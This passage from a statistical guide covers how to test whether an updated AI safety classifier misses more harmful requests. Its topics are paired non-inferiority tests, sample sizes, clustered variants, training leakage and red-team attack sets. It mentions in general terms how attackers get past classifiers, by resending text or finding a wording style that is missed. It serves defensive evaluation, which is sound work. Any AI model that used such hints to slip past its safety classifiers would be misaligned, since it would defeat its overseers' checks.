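Unlike d, the ratio also depends on a, the number of items that both versions miss. Four extra misses are a 4% increase if the old version missed 100 items, but a 40% increase if it missed 10. Items that both versions catch don't affect the ratio.

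In the running example, the ratio is 104/100, or 1.04, and the standard error is √(44/10,400), or 0.065. The upper bound is 1.04 × e^(1.645 × 0.065), or 1.16. The new version therefore misses at most 16% more harmful requests, which is within the 20% margin. It failed to meet that margin when the bound was 30%. For false positives, the ratio is 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.74, so the update removed between about a quarter and a half of false positives.

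*Tests for Equivalence Based on Proportion Ratio in Categorical Paired-Sample Data* suggests using the ratio of the two versions' rates when those rates vary a lot between categories, as a classifier's miss rates may between kinds of harm. But the ratio is unstable when misses are rare, and it is undefined if the old version misses nothing.

### When the samples really are separate

Pairing is sometimes impossible, such as when a developer sends half of live traffic to each version or has only the old version's published error counts. The comparison then has to use the standard error for separate samples, which is larger, and the simple formula again fails when errors are rare.

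The Farrington–Manning test deals with this in the same way as Tango's. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, the documentation for a statistics program, gives the formula. In terms of d, it is

z = (M − observed d) / √(p̃₀(1 − p̃₀)/n₀ + p̃₁(1 − p̃₁)/n₁),

where p̃₀ and p̃₁ are the most likely error rates of the old and new versions if the true difference were exactly M. If the running example had used separate samples, these rates would be 4.64% and 5.64%, and the p-value would be 0.126 instead of 0.125. With 100 harmful items per version and no misses by either, the simple formula would give an upper bound of zero, while this test gives 2.6 points.

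*Exact-corrected confidence interval for risk difference in noninferiority binomial trials* (2021) compares four methods on six datasets. In one, only the simple formula showed non-inferiority with a 5-point margin. In larger samples, all four methods gave similar intervals. A developer with hundreds of errors in each sample can therefore use any of them, but one with only a few should use a score or exact method.

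### When the verdict changes from run to run

Some classifiers, particularly those that write out their reasoning first, can give different verdicts on the same item. The results of a single run then contain both data noise, which comes from the choice of test items, and prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

A noisy classifier can produce discordant items even when nothing has changed. If each version misses a given request in half of its runs, the two will disagree about it half the time. Tango makes a similar point about medical treatments, rejecting an earlier suggestion that the number of discordant pairs is the main evidence of equivalence. Many discordant items therefore don't show that the versions differ, although having few does limit how large d can be.

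The developer can measure the noise by running the old version twice. Suppose the two runs disagree on 16 of the 2,000 harmful items, and the new version is equally noisy. The developer would then expect noise alone to produce about 16 of the 44 discordant items.

Averaging several runs reduces this noise. The developer runs each version K times, calculates for each item the share of runs in which each version missed it, and takes the difference. The average difference is d, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the n differences divided by √n. Miller shows that this standard error is, on average, about

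√((ω² + (σ₀² + σ₁²)/K) / n),

where ω² is the variance between items in the true difference, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the average run-to-run variances of the old and new versions. Each σ² is half the rate at which two runs of a version disagree. That is 0.004 here, which leaves 0.014 for ω².

| Runs of each version | Standard error, in points | Upper bound if d is still 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
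| 4 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| No limit | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The improvement is modest because most of the noise comes from the choice of items. Wang found much larger gains in tests of language models' problem-solving, where prediction noise usually exceeded data noise. In one comparison of two training methods on 500 programming tasks, averaging each method's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Wang cautions that all the data came from tests of whether answers were correct, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. It probably doesn't hold for a classifier that compares a score with a fixed threshold and gives nearly the same score every time.

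There are several ways to get repeated runs wrong:

- **Counting every run as a new item.** Ten runs on 2,000 items are not 20,000 independent items. Treating them that way would give a standard error of 0.10 points in the example, when the right figure is 0.27.
- **Using only the spread between runs as the error bar.** This leaves out data noise. A classifier that always gave the same verdicts would have no spread, so even a difference due entirely to the choice of items would look certain.
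- **Taking a majority vote.** If the deployed classifier runs once per request, a vote over ten runs measures a different and probably better system.
- **Lowering the temperature for the test.** Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Miller advises against changing it to reduce noise, because the change can also alter the average score. A request that gets through in 40% of runs at the normal setting might never get through at temperature zero.

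For models that answer in one word, Miller recommends replacing the sampled answer with the probability the model assigns to the correct one, which eliminates prediction noise. This works for a classifier whose deployed verdict is a random draw from those probabilities. If the deployed system instead flags every item whose probability of being "unsafe" is above a threshold, the developer should apply that threshold and count the errors, because averaging the probabilities would not give the system's error rate.

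Random verdicts also help attackers, because resending the same text gives them another chance to get it past the classifier. If attackers are likely to retry, the developer could use the same K runs to compare how many items each version misses at least once.

### What to publish

The miss rates alone, 5.0% and 5.2% on the same 2,000 items, aren't enough to reconstruct the paired result. The upper bound for d could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.37 points, depending on how many items both versions missed.

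Wang's rule of thumb for such cases is that, on many language-model tests, the standard error of the paired difference is close to that of a single model's score. In the running example, the rule gives a standard error of 0.49 points, which would put the upper bound almost exactly at the 1-point margin. The true standard error is a third smaller, probably because two versions of one classifier are more alike than two typical language models. The rule is helpful for judging other people's results but too rough for deciding whether to release a change.

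Miller recommends publishing the paired difference with its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. For a classifier with fixed verdicts, the four counts in the paired table are more useful, because readers can calculate all of those figures from them and apply their own margin. Readers also need to know whether any test items are related, because every formula above assumes that they are not. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that scores on a test of mathematical problem-solving varied more than three times as much when 100 problems came from 10 templates instead of 100.

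## How many test items are needed?

The new version passed the paired test with 2,000 harmful items, but a smaller test might have been enough. Harmful items are usually the expensive part of a test set because an expert has to write or check them. The number needed depends mainly on the margin, how often the two versions disagree, and how much worse the new version really is.

### The basic formula

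To pass, the new version needs an observed d below M − 1.645s, where M is the margin and s is the standard error.

Suppose that the true d is zero. The observed d then varies around zero, and 80% of the time it falls below 0.84s. For 80% power, the cut-off M − 1.645s must therefore equal 0.84s, which means that M = (1.645 + 0.84)s. When the true d is zero, the paired standard error is √(q/n), where q is the share of harmful items that are discordant. Solving for n gives

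n = (z₁ + z₂)² × q / M².

Here z₁ comes from the error level (1.645 for 5%, or 1.96 for 2.5%), and z₂ comes from the power (0.84 for 80%, or 1.28 for 90%). Halving the margin quadruples n, while halving the discordant share halves n.

In the running example, 44 of the 2,000 harmful items were discordant, so q is 2.2%. With a 1-point margin and 80% power, n is 6.18 × 0.022 / 0.01², or about 1,360 harmful items. A half-point margin needs about 5,440.

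With separate samples, 2p(1 − p) replaces q, where p is the miss rate. At a miss rate of 5% this is 9.5%, so each version needs about 5,870 harmful items of its own. A paired test would need the same number if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. Tango also found that power rises when paired results agree more often. In simulations with 80 pairs, a 10-point margin and treatments that each worked 80% of the time, power was 48% when the results were unrelated and 77% when they were strongly correlated.

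The simple formula gives slightly too few items if the developer plans to use Tango's score test. *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* describes a plan to compare two ways of finding prostate cancer in the same patients. The plan used a margin of 5 points, an expected discordant share of 10%, and 80% power at the 2.5% level. It called for 350 patients, based on a method from *Tests for equivalence or non-inferiority for paired binary data* (Liu, Hsueh and colleagues, 2001). The simple formula gives only 314. Calculating the noise in the test as if d were exactly M, as Tango does, raises this to 350. The same correction raises the running example from 1,360 items to about 1,510.

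Both figures rely on approximations. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that holds for any pattern of results. It requires about 180,000 harmful items for a 1-point margin. In their experiments on a public set of handwritten digits, the procedure kept the old model every time because the tests had too little statistical power.

### When the new version is a little worse, or better

If the true change is d rather than zero, the formula becomes

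n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (q − d²) / (M − d)².

The d² in the numerator has little effect, but the denominator has a large one, because the test now has to distinguish d from M rather than zero from M. The first row of the table is the basic case, and each other row changes one thing from that case.

| Margin, in points | Discordant share | True d, in points | Items for 80% power | Items for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
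| 1 | 2.2% | 0 | 1,360 | 1,880 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0 | 340 | 470 |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 0 | 5,440 | 7,540 |
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 620 | 860 |
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 3,090 | 4,280 |
| 1 | 2.2% | −0.5 | 600 | 840 |
| 1 | 2.2% | +0.2 | 2,120 | 2,940 |
| 1 | 2.2% | +0.5 | 5,430 | 7,530 |
| 1 | 2.2% | +0.8 | 33,900 | 47,000 |

A new version that is 0.5 points worse is acceptable under a 1-point margin, but showing that it is acceptable takes four times as many items as it would for a version that is no worse. If the new version is worse by exactly the margin, adding items will not help, because the test is designed to pass such a version only 5% of the time.

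Assuming no true change when choosing the number of items is therefore risky if the update is meant to reduce false flags, because such updates often cause a few extra misses. A new version that is really 0.5 percentage points worse would have only a 34% chance of passing a test with 1,360 items. With the 2,000 items in the running example, the chance of passing is about 91% if nothing has changed, 78% if the new version is 0.2 points worse and 45% if it is 0.5 points worse.

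The developer can also reduce the number of items needed by proposing a better version, for example by lowering its threshold before the test. If that brought the miss rate half a percentage point below the old version's, about 600 harmful items would be enough.

Many online calculators for paired data assume McNemar's test for a difference, not a non-inferiority test, and ask for the ratio of the two kinds of discordant item. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* shows that a smaller discordant share then requires more participants, because fewer of them provide evidence about the direction of the difference. A non-inferiority test with a fixed margin needs fewer items as the discordant share shrinks. A developer who uses the wrong calculator could therefore conclude that comparing two nearly identical versions requires a very large test set.

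### Planning for both error rates

The developer in the running example also has to show that false positives fell. Only 70 of the 20,000 harmless items (0.35%) were discordant. If the true fall is 0.20 percentage points, the formula with M set to zero gives about 5,400 harmless items for 80% power, far fewer than the developer used.

If the plan requires both tests to succeed, its overall power is lower than either test's. The two tests use different items, so their powers multiply, and 90% for each gives 81% overall. Giving both tests the same power can be wasteful, as Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*. Their example is a trial of scans for pancreatic cancer that needed 74 people with cancer and 47 without. Because 47% of recruits would have cancer, researchers had to recruit 157 people to get the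 74. That gave them 83 people without cancer, more than the 47 they needed. Stark and colleagues divide the power between the two tests so that neither group is larger than its test needs.

Because harmless items are easy to collect, a classifier's developer can use more of them to reduce the number of harmful items needed. With about 13,800 harmless items, the false-positive test has 99% power. The miss test then needs only 81% power for an overall power of 80%, which takes about 1,390 harmful items instead of the 1,880 needed for 90% power.

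The pancreatic trial found its cancer cases by recruiting from a mixed group of patients. This would be impractical for a rare kind of misuse, because if 100 requests per million are harmful, a developer would have to label 13.6 million requests to find 1,360 harmful ones. Collecting harmful and harmless items separately avoids this problem. *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests* (Alonzo, Moskowitz and Pepe, 2002) gives formulas for both kinds of study.

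Testing whether the new version's miss rate is below a fixed ceiling may take more items than comparing the two versions, because pairing doesn't help. If the true miss rate is 5%, showing that it is below 6% with 80% power takes about 3,300 harmful items, and showing that it is below 7% takes about 910. *Determining the sample size required to establish whether a medical device is non-inferior to an external benchmark* simulated this kind of test with a benchmark of 95% and a margin of 3 points. Power was 46% with 200 items and 94% with 800.

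### Relative margins

Alonzo and colleagues base their calculations on the ratio of two screening tests' accuracies instead of the difference. In the notation used here, their formula for showing that a new test is more sensitive than an old one is

n = ((z₁ + z₂) / ln r)² × q / (s₀ × s₁),

where s₀ and s₁ are the sensitivities of the old and new tests, r is s₁/s₀, and n counts only people who have the disease.

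The discordant share matters as much here as it did for differences. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* (McCray, Titman and colleagues, 2017) applies the formula to the same pancreatic trial, which aimed to show that an extra scan would raise sensitivity from 81% to 90%. The trial would need 186 people if the two procedures agreed as often as those figures allow, and 598 if they disagreed as often as possible.

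To test a relative margin for misses, the developer can replace the sensitivities with the two miss rates, and r with 1 plus the margin. If both versions miss 5% of harmful items and 2.2% are discordant, a 20% margin needs about 1,640 items. A 1-point margin allows the same rise, from 5% to 6%, but needs 1,360 because the two methods measure the distance to the margin on different scales. For separate samples, *Sample sizes for non-inferiority studies based on the difference between two proportions* (2020) also finds that the required sample size depends on whether researchers state the margin as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio. The developer should therefore specify the form of the margin in the plan.

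### When misses are very rare

If both versions miss 0.5% of harmful items, and their misses overlap as much as before, testing against a 20% relative margin takes about 16,400 harmful items. At a miss rate of 0.1%, it takes about 82,000. Few developers could collect that many for a serious kind of harm.

A developer who sees no misses in n independent items can still put an upper bound on the true miss rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound very close to 3/n. Medical researchers call this the "rule of three".

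| Harmful items, with no misses | 95% upper bound for the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 3 approximates −ln(0.05). The developer can replace it with 3.7 for 97.5% confidence or 4.6 for 99%. The medical framework *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. It also has reviewers check how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

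The rule is easy to use after a test but unreliable for planning one, because it applies only when there are no misses. One miss in 300 items raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.2%, well below the 1% limit, has only a 55% chance of no misses in 300 items. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about 0.07%, roughly a thirteenth of the limit.

The rule of three also can't show whether an update raised the error rate, because it uses only the new version's results. Suppose the new version misses none of 300 items, so its miss rate is probably below 1%. If the old version's true rate was 0.1% and the new one's is 0.8%, the update has multiplied misses by eight, but the new version would still have about a 9% chance of missing none of the 300.

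*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, for example, describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given methoxyflurane, a painkiller used in emergencies. If none of them had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected some patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a control group of similar size to judge whether the drug was responsible.

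Running both versions of the classifier on the same items allows a comparison. If neither version misses any of 300 items, Tango's method gives an upper bound of 0.89 percentage points for d. This is within a 1-point margin, but that margin is far too wide for a classifier that missed 0.1% of requests before the update.

### Estimating the discordant share

Developers rarely know q before they run both versions. It can't be smaller than the difference between the two miss rates, and if the versions' mistakes are unrelated, it equals p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁. For miss rates of 5.0% and 5.2%, these two values are 0.2% and 9.7%, a range too wide to plan with.

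A previous update of the same classifier may provide a better guess at q, the share of harmful items on which the two versions disagree. Otherwise the developer can run a pilot on harmful items that neither version saw in training. A version usually does better on items it was trained on, so including them would misrepresent q. Suppose the versions disagree on 7 of 300 pilot items, or 2.3%. The 95% Wilson interval for q runs from 1.1% to 4.7%, so a test with a 1-point margin could need between about 700 and 2,900 items. A developer with plenty of items can plan for the upper end.

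A developer with fewer can start small and adjust the size partway through:

1. Fix the margin, the analysis and the planned first batch, say 900 harmful items.
2. Run both versions on the batch, with a script that reports only the total number of discordant items and not how many went against each version.
3. Recalculate n from that total. If 23 items are discordant, q is 2.6% and n is about 1,580.
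4. Add the missing 680 items and run the planned test once, on all 1,580.

Hiding the direction of the disagreements makes this safe. Someone who knew that the first batch favoured the new version could stop there, which would raise the chance of passing a bad update (a later section covers repeated looks at the data). Stark and colleagues re-estimate q in this way. In their simulations, the procedure kept the error rate at or below its target and brought power close to the intended 80%, whereas a fixed plan with a wrong guess for q did not do both.

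The total number of disagreements limits how much the error rates can differ. If two versions disagree on 0.3% of harmful requests, their error rates on those requests can't differ by a full percentage point. But a developer who follows the rule can use the total only to set the size of the test, not to choose a convenient time to stop.

McCray and colleagues show that putting interim figures straight into a sample-size formula can give an impossible answer. After 187 people had taken part in the pancreatic trial, the formula gave a new total of 242. If the two procedures had agreed on slightly more of the cancers, it would have given −22, because the observed agreement would have been higher than the planned sensitivities allowed. McCray and colleagues instead used the level of agreement that best fitted the data while remaining consistent with the planned sensitivities, which gave a total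 of 275.

They also found that the recalculated total varies widely when the first batch is small. In one set of simulations, where the right total was a little over 400, its standard deviation was 170 after a first batch of 50 people and 78 after one of 200. They suggest making the first batch as large as the smallest total the trial could need. For a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin, a reasonable minimum is 268 harmful items, the fewest with which the new version can pass Tango's test if the two versions agree on every item. At a discordant share of 2.2%, though, 268 items would contain only about six disagreements, so a first batch several times larger is better.

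### Calculating power by simulation

When the expected number of discordant items is small, simulation is more reliable than a formula. The developer assumes a true share for each kind of discordant item, such as 1.1% missed only by the new version and 1.1% missed only by the old one. A program then draws thousands of simulated test sets of the planned size and applies the planned test to each. The share that pass is the estimated power, which is accurate to within about 1 percentage point with 10,000 draws.

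With 300 harmful items and a 1-point margin, the simple formula gives a power of 32%, but the true power with Tango's test is about 26%.

The developer should also simulate a version that is worse by exactly the margin and check that it passes no more than about 5% of the time. If the new version alone misses 1.6% of items and the old version alone misses 0.6%, Tango's test on 300 items passes the new version about 4% of the time. In simulations of paired data with missing results, *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* found that another method wrongly passed treatments nearly 20% of the time in some settings.

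The simulation must use the test named in the plan, because tests differ in power. Fagerland and colleagues compared several tests for a difference in paired data and found that the mid-p test needed at most three more pairs than the ordinary McNemar test to reach the same power. The usual exact test had considerably less power than either.

All of these calculations treat the items as unrelated. *Power and sample size requirements for non-inferiority* reports that if the test set contains clusters, such as many variants of one prompt, power depends mainly on the number of clusters and less on their size.

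### What 300 harmful items can show

If a team can collect only 300 harmful items and the discordant share is again about 2.2%, a new version that is no worse than the old one has about a one in four chance of passing with a 1-point margin. To raise that chance to 80%, the team would need a margin of about 2.6 points, which would let the miss rate rise from 5% to 7.6%, an increase very few people would accept for a serious harm.

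The team can still report a bound. The table gives Tango's upper bound for several possible results.

| Missed only by the new version | Missed only by the old version | Upper bound for d, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.38 |

In the third row, the two versions have the same measured miss rate, but the team can claim only that any rise in the true rate is less than about 1.6 points. An honest report of the second row would read: "On 300 requests of this kind, the new version missed one that the old version caught. With 95% confidence, any rise in the miss rate is less than 1.5 points. The test was too small to rule out a rise of 1 point."

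If the new version misses none of the 300, the team can add that its miss rate on such requests is below 1%. If it misses 15, the team can say the rate is below about 7.5%. In neither case can the team say that the new version is "no worse than before".

A 300-item test is much better at catching a bad update than at showing that an update is safe to release. If the new version introduces misses on 3% of the requests it should catch and fixes none of the old misses, the test will find five or more new misses about 95% of the time. Five new misses and no fixes are good evidence that the new version is worse. So it makes sense to run the test early and drop any candidate that does badly, even though a good result is not enough for a release.

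A team that can't collect more items should normally keep the old version. Alternatively, it could run both versions and flag anything that either one flags. Misses then can't rise, so the team doesn't need to test for that. In the running example, the combination would flag 0.58% of harmless requests, up from 0.50% for the old version alone. That would defeat the purpose of an update meant to reduce false flags, but the combination could suit an update meant to catch a new kind of attack.

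## Which requests should the test items represent?

A classifier has a different error rate for each population of requests, so a test result applies only to requests like the ones in the test. At least four populations matter for a safety classifier.

| Population | Error | Whom it concerns | Possible source of test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | False positives | Most users | A random sample of live requests |
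| Harmless requests close to a harmful subject | False positives | Chemists, doctors, security engineers | Exam questions, or traffic filtered by topic |
| Plain harmful requests | Misses | People who ask openly for harmful help | Experts who write them |
| Disguised harmful requests | Misses | People who try to get past the classifier | Red-teamers, whom the developer asks to attack the system |

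*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, shows how much a false-positive rate can depend on which requests are tested. Its classifiers, which guard against help with chemical weapons, flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of school and university exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, whose questions are at graduate level. Both sets are harmless, yet the GPQA rate is 17 times the MMLU rate. On 1,000 chemistry queries from real chatbot users, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to those the main model had already refused. On ordinary traffic, they increased the refusal rate by less than half a percentage point.

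Each of these figures is right for its own population. A developer who tests only on ordinary traffic would hardly notice if an update made the classifier wrongly flag specialists' requests much more often. If one request in 10,000 resembles a GPQA question, doubling the flags on such questions from 26% to 52% adds less than 0.003 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate.

The same problem affects misses. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that a clean result on one population puts no upper limit on the harm rate in another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. Prompts within the public sets scored 0.18 on a measure of shared vocabulary, compared with 0.057 between those prompts and the user queries. This suggests that the sets differ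 from ordinary use, but they might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### Sampling by stratum

A random sample of traffic contains very few specialist requests. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the traffic into groups called strata, takes as many items as needed from each, and then weights the results by each stratum's share of the traffic:

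d = Σ wₖdₖ, with standard error √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²),

where wₖ is the share of stratum k, dₖ is the change in its error rate and sₖ is the standard error of that change.

In the running example, the estimate that the update removes 2,000 false flags per million requests assumed that the 20,000 harmless items were a random sample of traffic. Suppose instead that the developer had deliberately collected many items close to a harmful subject.

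| | Close to a harmful subject | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Share of harmless traffic | 2% | 98% |
| Flagged by the old version | 90 (1.80%) | 10 (0.07%) |
| Flagged by the new version | 45 (0.90%) | 15 (0.10%) |
| Change, in points | −0.90 | +0.03 |

The totals are still 100 and 60, but the reweighted change is 0.02 × (−0.90) + 0.98 × 0.033, or about +0.015 percentage points. The update would add roughly 150 false flags per million harmless requests instead of removing 2,000. If the new version alone flags 10 of the ordinary items and the old version alone flags 5, the 90% interval runs from about 270 fewer to 570 more false flags per million, so there is no longer evidence that false positives fell across all traffic. The update is still a clear improvement for specialists, and the developer should report both results.

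To find the weights, the developer has to sort a random sample of traffic by subject, probably with a language model. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to collect their chemistry queries and kept only conversations that it rated as chemistry with at least 99% confidence. That gives a clean sample but leaves out borderline conversations, which could have a different false-positive rate.

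Nobody knows how much weight to give plain and disguised harmful requests, because a developer can't count the disguised ones it fails to notice. Suppose half of the 2,000 harmful items are plain and half are disguised. Among the plain items, the new version misses 6 that the old version catches, and the old version misses 14 that the new one catches. Among the disguised items, the counts are 18 and 6. The miss rate has fallen by 0.8 points for plain requests and risen by 1.2 points for disguised ones. The overall change is +0.2 points only because the developer collected equal numbers of each. If 90% of harmful traffic were plain, the change would be −0.6 points, and if 90% were disguised, it would be +1.0. It is better to set a separate margin for each kind of request, because an average depends on a guess about the mix.

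### When test items are variants of one another

Harmful items are expensive, so testers may reword or translate a small number of prompts to make a large test. The variants of a prompt form a cluster, because a classifier that misses one is more likely to miss the others. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an extreme case, an evaluation set with 17,942 rows built from nine distinct sentences.

Survey statisticians measure the lost information with the design effect,

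1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the paired differences (the +1, −1 and 0 scores from the earlier paired analysis).

Suppose the 2,000 harmful items in the running example are 20 variants of each of 100 prompts, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the items carry about as much information as 417 unrelated ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √4.8, from 0.33 to 0.73 points. The upper bound for d rises from 0.75 to 1.40 points, so the new version no longer meets the 1-point margin.

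The next table keeps the total at 2,000 items and ρ at 0.2.

| Prompts | Variants of each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound for d, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 2,000 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 5 | 1.8 | 1,111 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 20 | 4.8 | 417 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 100 | 20.8 | 96 | 2.69 |

Writing more variants of the same 100 prompts would not make the new version pass. At a correlation of 0.2, no number of variants can give more information than 100/0.2, or 500, unrelated items, and with the same observed results the upper bound would stay above 1.29 points. The developer needs more prompts. With 20 variants of each of the 100 prompts, even a correlation slightly over 0.06 is enough to make the new version fail.

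The true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.2. Miller compared standard errors with and without an allowance for clusters on tests of Anthropic's models. The allowance made the standard error 3.05 times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on another reading test. On maths problems translated into ten languages, it made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. These figures are for the scores of a single model. The correlation between paired differences may well be lower, because an item that both versions miss scores 0, which removes much of the difficulty that variants share. But it can also be high, for example when retraining creates a new weakness that affects every variant of a prompt.

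### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

The developer doesn't have to guess ρ. Miller gives a formula for the clustered standard error of a paired difference, which amounts to

√(Σ(T − md)²) / n.

Here T is the total score of one prompt's variants, m is the number of variants, n is the number of items in the whole test, and the sum runs over the prompts. If the 44 discordant items all came from different prompts, the squares would add up to about 44 and the standard error would be 0.33 points, as before. Suppose instead that the new version alone misses 10 variants of one prompt, the old version alone misses 9 variants of another, three more prompts have two discordant variants each (both missed by the same version), and the remaining 19 discordant items come from 19 other prompts. The squares then add up to 100 + 81 + 12 + 19 = 212, mostly because of the first two prompts,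 and the standard error is 0.73 points.

The cluster bootstrap reaches a similar answer by resampling:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats. Keep all 20 variants of each prompt together, with both versions' verdicts.
2. Calculate d for this new set.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. Take the value that 95% of the results fall below as the upper bound.

Drawing single items instead would break up the clusters and give an interval that is too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can resample whole clusters. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks models by the research ideas they propose, used both methods on 1,200 comparisons in groups of six. Resampling whole groups gave intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons.

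Medical researchers face the same problem when they examine several arteries in each patient. *Accelerated stress CMR for the detection of significant coronary artery disease* tested a faster heart scan for non-inferiority with a 5% margin. It resampled patients and then arteries within each patient.

Both methods are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5% test has a true error rate of 8% to 12%. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), one effect on harmful answers had a p-value of 0.025 by the ordinary method and 0.18 by a cluster bootstrap with only 20 items. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result because the estimate was in the same direction in 99.5% of the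 resamples and a few unstable resamples had inflated the bootstrap p-value. That may be fair for a research finding, but if a release depended on which method was right, the developer would do better to write more prompts.

Even 100 prompts may be too few to compare misses. In the example above, only 24 of them have any discordant variants. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also fail on small tests, and instead used a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate.

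Besides rewording, items may be related because the same expert wrote them, the same language model generated them, or they came from the same conversation. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* grouped disputed cases by the pair of radiologists who had read them. Sharma and colleagues held out 5,681 attack attempts for testing, all aimed at the same ten queries about chemical weapons, but calculated their error bars as if the attempts were independent. With about 568 attempts per query, even a correlation of 0.02 between attempts at the same query would give a design effect of about 12, and the error bars would need to be three and a half times as wide. Attempts that use the same method of attack are probably related as well. When items belong to two kinds of group, the developer should calculate the clustered standard error for each grouping and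 use at least the larger one.

Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters alongside the number of items. *KinyaMed* is stricter and rejects any part of an evaluation set with too few distinct sentences, however many rows that part has.

### Leakage into training

A test item leaks when it, or something very like it, ends up in a classifier's training data. If both versions trained on the same leaked items, both miss rates look too low. A leak into only the new version's data is worse for a comparison. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 harmful items leak into the new version's training data and it learns to catch all of them. At a miss rate of 5%, that removes about 10 misses and lowers d by 0.5 points, so a new version that is really half a point worse would look no worse.

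Published test sets are particularly likely to leak into training data. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a detector that scored perfectly on a benchmark overlapping with public data but caught none of the harmful prompts in a set it had not seen. The second set also contained different kinds of attack, so leakage may explain only part of the gap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts and suggests contaminated training data as a possible reason, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

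When training data contain paraphrases and translations, removing exact copies can still leave versions of the same prompt in both the training and test sets. The developer should divide the original prompts between training and testing before creating variants, so that all versions of a prompt stay in the same set. *KinyaMed* merges all phrasings of one concept into a single cluster for this reason, even though this leaves the test with fewer independent items. Sharma and colleagues built their separate attack set from methods and text changes that were absent from their training data. This also tests whether a classifier can handle unfamiliar attacks, though the ten target queries stayed the same.

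### Test sets built from known misses

Developers naturally save the harmful requests that got past the current classifier. These requests are useful for training and for checking that a particular failure has been fixed, but they make a badly biased test of whether the new version is better.

In the running example, the old version missed 100 harmful items, and the new version catches 20 of them. A test made up of only those 100 items would show the miss rate falling from 100% to 80%. But the new version also misses 24 harmful items that the old version caught, so it misses four more than the old version over the whole test. The 100-item test leaves out those 24 because it includes only items the old version missed.

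Adding known misses to a fair test is nearly as bad. Suppose the developer adds 100 misses found through user reports to the original 2,000 items, and the new version again catches 20 of them. The discordant counts become 24 and 40, and d changes from +0.2 to −0.76 points. The upper bound is −0.14 points, so the developer would conclude without justification that the new version misses less.

The bias can also favour the old version. If every harmful item comes from traffic that the old version flagged, its miss rate in the test must be zero, so the new version can only tie or do worse. A fair test needs items from a source that doesn't depend on either version's verdicts, such as experts who write requests without seeing those verdicts. Known misses belong in a separate list that doesn't count towards d.

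### What a fixed test can't show about people who adapt

Even a complete record of the attacks that fooled the old version would not be a random sample of future attacks, because people had looked for that version's weak points and had some reason to stop once they found one. The record also contains little information about requests that the old version handled well and the new version handles badly, since attackers had no reason to keep making them.

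Sharma and colleagues tested an improved system on prompts that red-teamers had written against an earlier prototype. Fewer of the attacks succeeded, but the researchers caution that the results may not be fully representative, because the red-teamers had never targeted the improved system.

If a new version passes a non-inferiority test on well-chosen, unrelated items, the developer has evidence that misses have not risen by the margin among requests that people wrote without studying the new version. The miss rate does not measure how long a determined person would need to find a way past the classifier, whether the same approach would then work for many other requests, or how quickly other people would learn of it. Two versions can both miss 5% of a fixed test while one has scattered misses and the other misses nearly every request written in a certain style. An attacker who discovers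 that style will do far better against the second version. A prompt with ten newly missed variants may be a sign of such a weakness, which is another reason to look at clusters.

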